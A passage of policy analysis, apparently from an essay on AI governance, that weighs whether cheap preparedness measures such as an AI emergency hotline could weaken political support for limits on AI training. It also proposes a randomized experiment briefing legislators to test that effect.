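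For AI, a hotline could be comparable to the green electricity scheme, and a limit on training to the tax. The hotline costs little and offends nobody, while the limit would anger powerful companies. Hagmann's result is therefore a better reason than the climate adaptation studies to worry that preparedness could weaken support for prevention, at least where a minister can claim credit for the easy measure. It also suggests that stating plainly what a hotline can't do, such as recall a stolen model, could reduce this effect.

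Choosing policies in a survey is much easier than dividing a real budget between departments, with lobbyists and rivals watching. The history of pandemic funding, in which governments neglected both preparedness and prevention, involves real budgets but no random assignment. Researchers could get better evidence by briefing some randomly chosen legislators on AI emergency plans and others on limits for developers, then tracking the bills and budget requests each group supported. Even if all 535 voting members of Congress took part, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more between the two groups.
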